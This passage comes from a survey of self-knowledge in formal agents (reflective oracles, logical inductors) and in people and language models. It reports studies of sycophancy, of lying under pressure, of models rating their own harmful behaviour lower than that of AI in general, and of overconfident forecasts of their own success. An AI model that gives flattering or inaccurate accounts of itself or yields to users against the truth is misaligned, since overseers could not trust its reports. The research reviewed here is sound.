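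where values run from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes A. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is best. The agent never has to find out whether two very close values are exactly equal. A Bayesian agent of this kind can thus give positive weight to a world that contains other agents as powerful as itself.

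A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the players must also learn which game they are in. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match while the second wins if they differ. Each player is Bayesian, with a prior that makes it nearly certain that any departure from its fixed plan would bring zero reward forever. The first player's plan is to repeat heads, heads, tails, and the second's is to show heads every time. The second player therefore wins only a third of the rounds. It could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it never tries this, so it never discovers its mistake, even though it can predict what it actually sees extremely well.

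Thompson sampling overcomes this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to the hypothesis's current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. These random choices lead the agent to explore enough to learn the game. If all the agents in a computable game do this, the probability that a given agent is playing within any fixed margin of its best reply tends to 1.

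Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, later reported that it had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly. It had concentrated on unknown games, where the agents need Thompson sampling. Their 2025 paper supplies the missing result, that the play of Bayesian players in known repeated games approaches equilibrium. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time at random. Bayesian reasoning does not require a player to randomise, but the oracle's random answers can make it do so.

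### Predicting oneself as part of a universe

The agents in the 2016 paper predict only their percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates everything, including the agent's behaviour. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses include the universes that contain such agents. The agent's predictions of its whole future, including its own actions, therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, which was not guaranteed for Joint AIXI.

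Modelling itself in this way also gives an agent evidence about others. Suppose one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to specify. Two unrelated agents take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of one agent take little more than 1,000, so a Solomonoff prior gives far more weight to a universe with two copies than to any particular universe with an unrelated pair. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff priors link an agent's behaviour to its environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

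This can change what the agent does. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will act as it does expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed would defect. Decision theorists disagree about which agent is reasoning correctly.

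If both agents always cooperate, though, neither learns how the other would have responded to defection. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. The agents can reach this equilibrium even if they accurately predict what they will do but have false beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently.

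The same paper introduces a second kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the agent's own mixture. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not reassign the probability lost to programs that never finish. But all agents must share the same prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it cannot plan infinitely far ahead.

Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead may never come to act as well as its own beliefs allow, however large that number is. With some choices of universal machine, this happens in a computable environment even though the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and assumes that it will then behave as its self-model predicts. Its designers hoped that the horizon would lengthen by itself, because once the self-model has learned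 that the agent plans one step ahead, looking one step beyond that amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Letting the number of steps grow without limit, while the calculations become more precise, avoids the failure.

### Beliefs as market prices

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs without running them to the end. A real reasoner has to compute the answers, and standard probability theory doesn't account for reasoners who haven't finished computing. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't worked out the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10%. Likewise, an agent may have to estimate what its own program will output before it has computed the answer.

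In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat such beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Each day the learner publishes its prices, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

A trader is a program that responds to each day's prices with orders to buy and sell. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, defines exploitation using every assignment of true or false to the sentences that is consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if, across these assignments, the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The market is a logical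 inductor if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it.

Many good properties follow from this condition. Suppose the price of some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Since no trader can do this forever, every price must converge. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and that a sentence nobody can prove or refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. If no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents as n grows. In the limit, the prices also predict sequences of bits at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant.

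Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Their algorithm combines the traders into one and searches each day for prices at which this combined trader could gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because a trader's orders, by definition, change continuously with prices.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

A program computes the prices, so the sentences can be about the prices. For any sentence A, let B be the sentence that today's price of A is between 40 and 50 cents. According to the introspection theorem in *Logical Induction*, B's price is close to $1 if A's price is inside that range by more than a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. For any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, both the margin and the error in B's price can shrink to zero as the days pass.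 If A's price is 45 cents, B's price will eventually be close to $1. If A's price is 40.001 cents, the theorem gives no guarantee about B's price until the margin falls below a thousandth of a cent.

The margin allows for paradoxical sentences. For each day n, let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If that price is 70 cents, Sₙ is true and a buyer makes 30 cents. If it is 90 cents, Sₙ is false and a seller makes 90 cents. Traders would profit without limit if such errors kept occurring, so the price of Sₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any probability, not just 80%.

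The continuity requirement is essential here. A trader who could buy whenever the price was below 80 cents and sell whenever it was 80 or more would make at least 20 cents every day, whatever prices the market set. A trader whose orders change continuously with the price must buy less and less as it approaches 80 cents from below, until at some point the orders fall to zero. The market is safe from such traders, but not from an opponent who can read the exact price and react abruptly.

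The price of Sₙ on day n is still a definite number, but it is always on the wrong side of the threshold. If it is 79.9999 cents, for example, Sₙ is true and the share is worth a full dollar. In that case, later prices of Sₙ move towards $1 once the theorem prover has had time to calculate the day-n price.

Even for ordinary sentences, this self-knowledge becomes accurate only in the limit. We could set every price to 50 cents for the first billion days and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a bounded profit in a finite number of days. So the condition guarantees nothing about any particular day, including how accurate the market's beliefs about its own prices are. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones, but the inductor has no useful estimate of when those beliefs will be reliable.

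### Comparing the two constructions

| | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | an oracle that every agent shares | a theorem prover and traders limited to efficient, continuous strategies |
| Knowledge of its own probabilities | as exact as the number of queries allows, from the start | accurate in the limit |
| Forecast for a contrarian machine | one half | tends to one half |
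| Guidance for action | optimal planning | none |
| Cost | no program can compute it exactly | computable, but very inefficient |

The two forecasts of one half mean different things. A contrarian that consults a reflective oracle copies the oracle's coin toss, so it prints 1 with probability one half. A contrarian that calculates a logical inductor's price and does the opposite has a fixed output, and a forecast near one half means only that efficient traders cannot exploit the remaining error. Because the logical inductor is computable, a series of such outputs is a Putnam sequence for it, and the inductor does no better than guessing on that sequence.

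Anyone using a reflective oracle would have to stop the search at some level, and a contrarian could then run the stopped search and do the opposite. Meulemans and colleagues think practical approximations, such as neural networks, would probably lose the grain of truth too, and say it is an open question how much this would matter. They also point out that agents with a common oracle, unlike strangers meeting for the first time, have in effect agreed on their answers in advance.

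Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless regard reflective oracles as an excellent way to put an agent inside its world. The search can give an answer at any time and keeps improving it indefinitely, which no one has shown for exact AIXI. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so the theory does not explain how it would think about making itself smarter.

A logical inductor does not need the oracle, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and the known bounds on how fast its beliefs converge are poor. It also cannot prioritize questions, so an agent that relied on it would need another way to choose what to think about and what to do.

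## People and language models reporting on themselves

Reflective oracles and logical inductors have self-knowledge only in proofs, because nobody can run either in practice. People and language models describe themselves all the time, and experimenters can check those descriptions. People and models are both often wrong about themselves, usually about things no theorem prevents them from knowing.

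### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

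In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. They explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

People also named causes that had no effect. Some students read a passage from a novel with a description of a baby's messy crib, and 86% of them said the description had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students who read the passage without the description rated its impact just as high. After seeing the missing description, these students predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group had wrongly reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their reactions using general theories about what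 affects people, and are right only when the theory happens to be right.

These experiments tested people's knowledge of their own design, meaning what makes them respond as they do. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that position may have been only one of several influences, so a shopper who named another could have been right, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. Later critics added that the two researchers had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is meant to report. A shopper might know that one pair seemed softer without knowing that its position made it seem so. The experiments show that people often misidentify the causes of their responses, which is a narrower failure than having no access to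 their own minds.

People can also mispredict what they will do. In many experiments, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that each witness to an emergency is less likely to help when more witnesses are present. They described these experiments to other people and asked how they would behave. According to Nisbett and Wilson, these people all predicted that the presence of others would not affect their own behavior or anyone else's.

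### Comparing a self-prediction with an outsider's

Even a correct self-prediction may involve no special self-knowledge. A man who predicts that he will order coffee may rely on the same evidence as a friend who predicts it. Researchers therefore test whether a system can predict its own behavior better than an equally informed outsider can, an advantage philosophers call privileged access.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case that fails the test. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. One model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection, but a different model could also identify that temperature from the sentence's style.

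In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the test to predictions of behaviour. For example, they asked a model to predict the second character of its continuation of the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", then gave it the phrase in a separate conversation and checked. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. They then tested both on new kinds of question.

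| Model whose behaviour they had to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More data did not close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The advantage was clear for the stronger models but only 0.8 percentage points for the older GPT-3.5.

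Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Its early layers might compute that the answer would be "Fuji", and later layers might extract the "u". Self-simulation would explain why the method failed on longer tasks. When asked to predict the main character's name in a story it would write, or the length of its response, a trained model did no better than always guessing the most common answer. To predict the name this way, it would have had to compose the whole story internally before producing a word. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user challenged it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

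A later experiment found no advantage in self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

### A general theory of AI assistants

In the broadest test so far, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) also measured behaviour. They compared 12 versions of language models on nine sets of tests, which covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to users who dispute a correct answer. They asked each model how often it would do these things in different situations, then calculated the correlation between its predictions and its actual behaviour. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions do not track the behaviour.

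| Prediction | Information given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model's, about itself | description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's, about AI agents in general | description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model's, about itself | exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's, about AI agents in general | exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models', about themselves | exact test questions | 0.35 |

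The models apparently relied on a shared theory of how AI assistants behave, much as the students relied on a shared theory of how readers react. On some of the tests, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so the models had plenty to know about themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. Models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

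Self-knowledge did not detectably improve with capability. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro described themselves about as poorly as much smaller models, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar think the cause lies in training. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, but ordinary training doesn't reward them for tracking their own tendencies. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions. But it also changed the behaviour, just as the pollster's first forecast shifted the vote, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training.

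These results are compatible with Binder's. A model can work out the second character of a short answer while it processes the question, but how often it gives in to users depends on its responses across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents that rate.

### Reporting a rule learned in training

Some models can learn to describe part of their own design. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Each character gave weights to five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. The models saw only the correct choices, not the weights. The researchers asked the models for the weights in a separate conversation.

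A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could explain its choices. At an early stage of training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report. Smaller models in the same family chose about as well but did not learn to report accurately.

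The choice of layers to train mattered as well as size. A 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its rule became markedly better at it when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that a model can describe a rule only if training stores it early enough in the network for the layers that produce descriptions to use it.

### Inserting a concept into a model's activity

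Experiments at the AI company Anthropic, first published in 2025, tested whether models can report their present state. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and then identified the concept correctly.

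Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others success was only weakly related to capability.

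One objection is that an injection may simply make a model more likely to answer yes. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) report in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that Ely Hahami and colleagues found this bias in their own experiments. Lindsey had checked for it by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, and found no increase in yes answers.

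In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise an objection that is harder to answer. They added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without changing its activations directly. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even after instructions explaining the difference, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a similar view in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* after repeating Lindsey's experiment on Qwen and Llama models. These models detected many injections without false alarms, but often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. Detecting that something is unusual still provides some information about the model's state, but much less than a report of what the model is thinking.

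The detection rate also depends heavily on training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model detected 10.8% of injections. They then removed the pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests, because they suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts. Detection rose to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

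Rubin and colleagues set an easier task, which avoids yes-or-no answers. They altered a model's activations during one of the nine sentences it read and asked it to say which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of training (OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters) | Classifier's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
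| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the information was already in the network, but the model could not yet use it to answer. Even after training, the model got only 37.7% right when the researchers altered a later layer. Since a simple classifier can do this task, success at it is weak evidence that a model could explain its reasoning.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), larger models were somewhat better at comparing the strengths of injections. Gemma models with about 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored roughly 85%, 90% and 95%. Wording can matter as much as size. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, though the same document helped a Qwen model.

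### Forecasting their own success

Models also tend to overestimate their abilities. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks each, then asked a fresh copy of the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded conjectures that were unclear or already solved, which left 87 forecasts to check.

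| Model | Task | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | programming, after the attempt | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | programming, after the attempt | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | programming, after the attempt | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | open conjectures, before the attempt | 62% | 10% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, which is remarkable, but it had predicted that it would settle about 54. The way it chose problems probably widened the gap, because picking the problems it rated most promising tends to favor those it overrated.

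Its forecasts were still useful for ranking the conjectures. If we pick at random one conjecture it settled and one it did not, there is a 71% chance that it gave the settled one the higher forecast. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

Seeing more of its own work does not reliably improve a model's forecast of whether it will succeed. In the programming study, forecasts made before an attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, though the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution raises the model's confidence. Asking the model to look for bugs made it less overconfident. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) studied eight models that acted in a physical environment. Their forecasts started close to complete success and fell towards the true result as they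 worked, but generally stayed too high.

Stronger models are sometimes better calibrated. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that on command-line computing tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. Part of this difference may arise because a model that succeeds more often has less room to overestimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but it found no trend with capability among GPT or Llama models.

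### Errors that no theorem requires

Breuer's theorem rules out a complete record of one's own present state, but the experiments require far less information. Identifying which of nine sentences was altered takes about 3.2 bits, and OLMo's activations contained that information while its answers were still at chance.

Wolpert's theorem concerns questions whose correct answer depends on the answer given, but a model's confidence about a conjecture doesn't make the conjecture harder to prove. Khaitan and colleagues found that the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.351. Giving every conjecture a 10% chance would have reduced this to 0.093, but choosing that figure would have required knowing roughly how often the model succeeds. In the programming study, a simple rescaling of GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts reduced the average gap between forecast and actual success from 42 percentage points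 to 1, but could not improve the model's poor ranking of solutions.

Most of these errors therefore seem to come from how the models are built and trained. Something similar may be true of people. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn attribute many failures of self-knowledge to people having no conscious access to much of their minds, including processes involved in perception and attitudes.

Predicting a long answer comes closest to a theoretical limit, since no general method can predict a program's output much faster than running it. A model that must name the hero of a story it hasn't yet written, in a single pass, may not have enough computation to do so. If it could write the story first, with the randomness turned off, it could read the name in the text.
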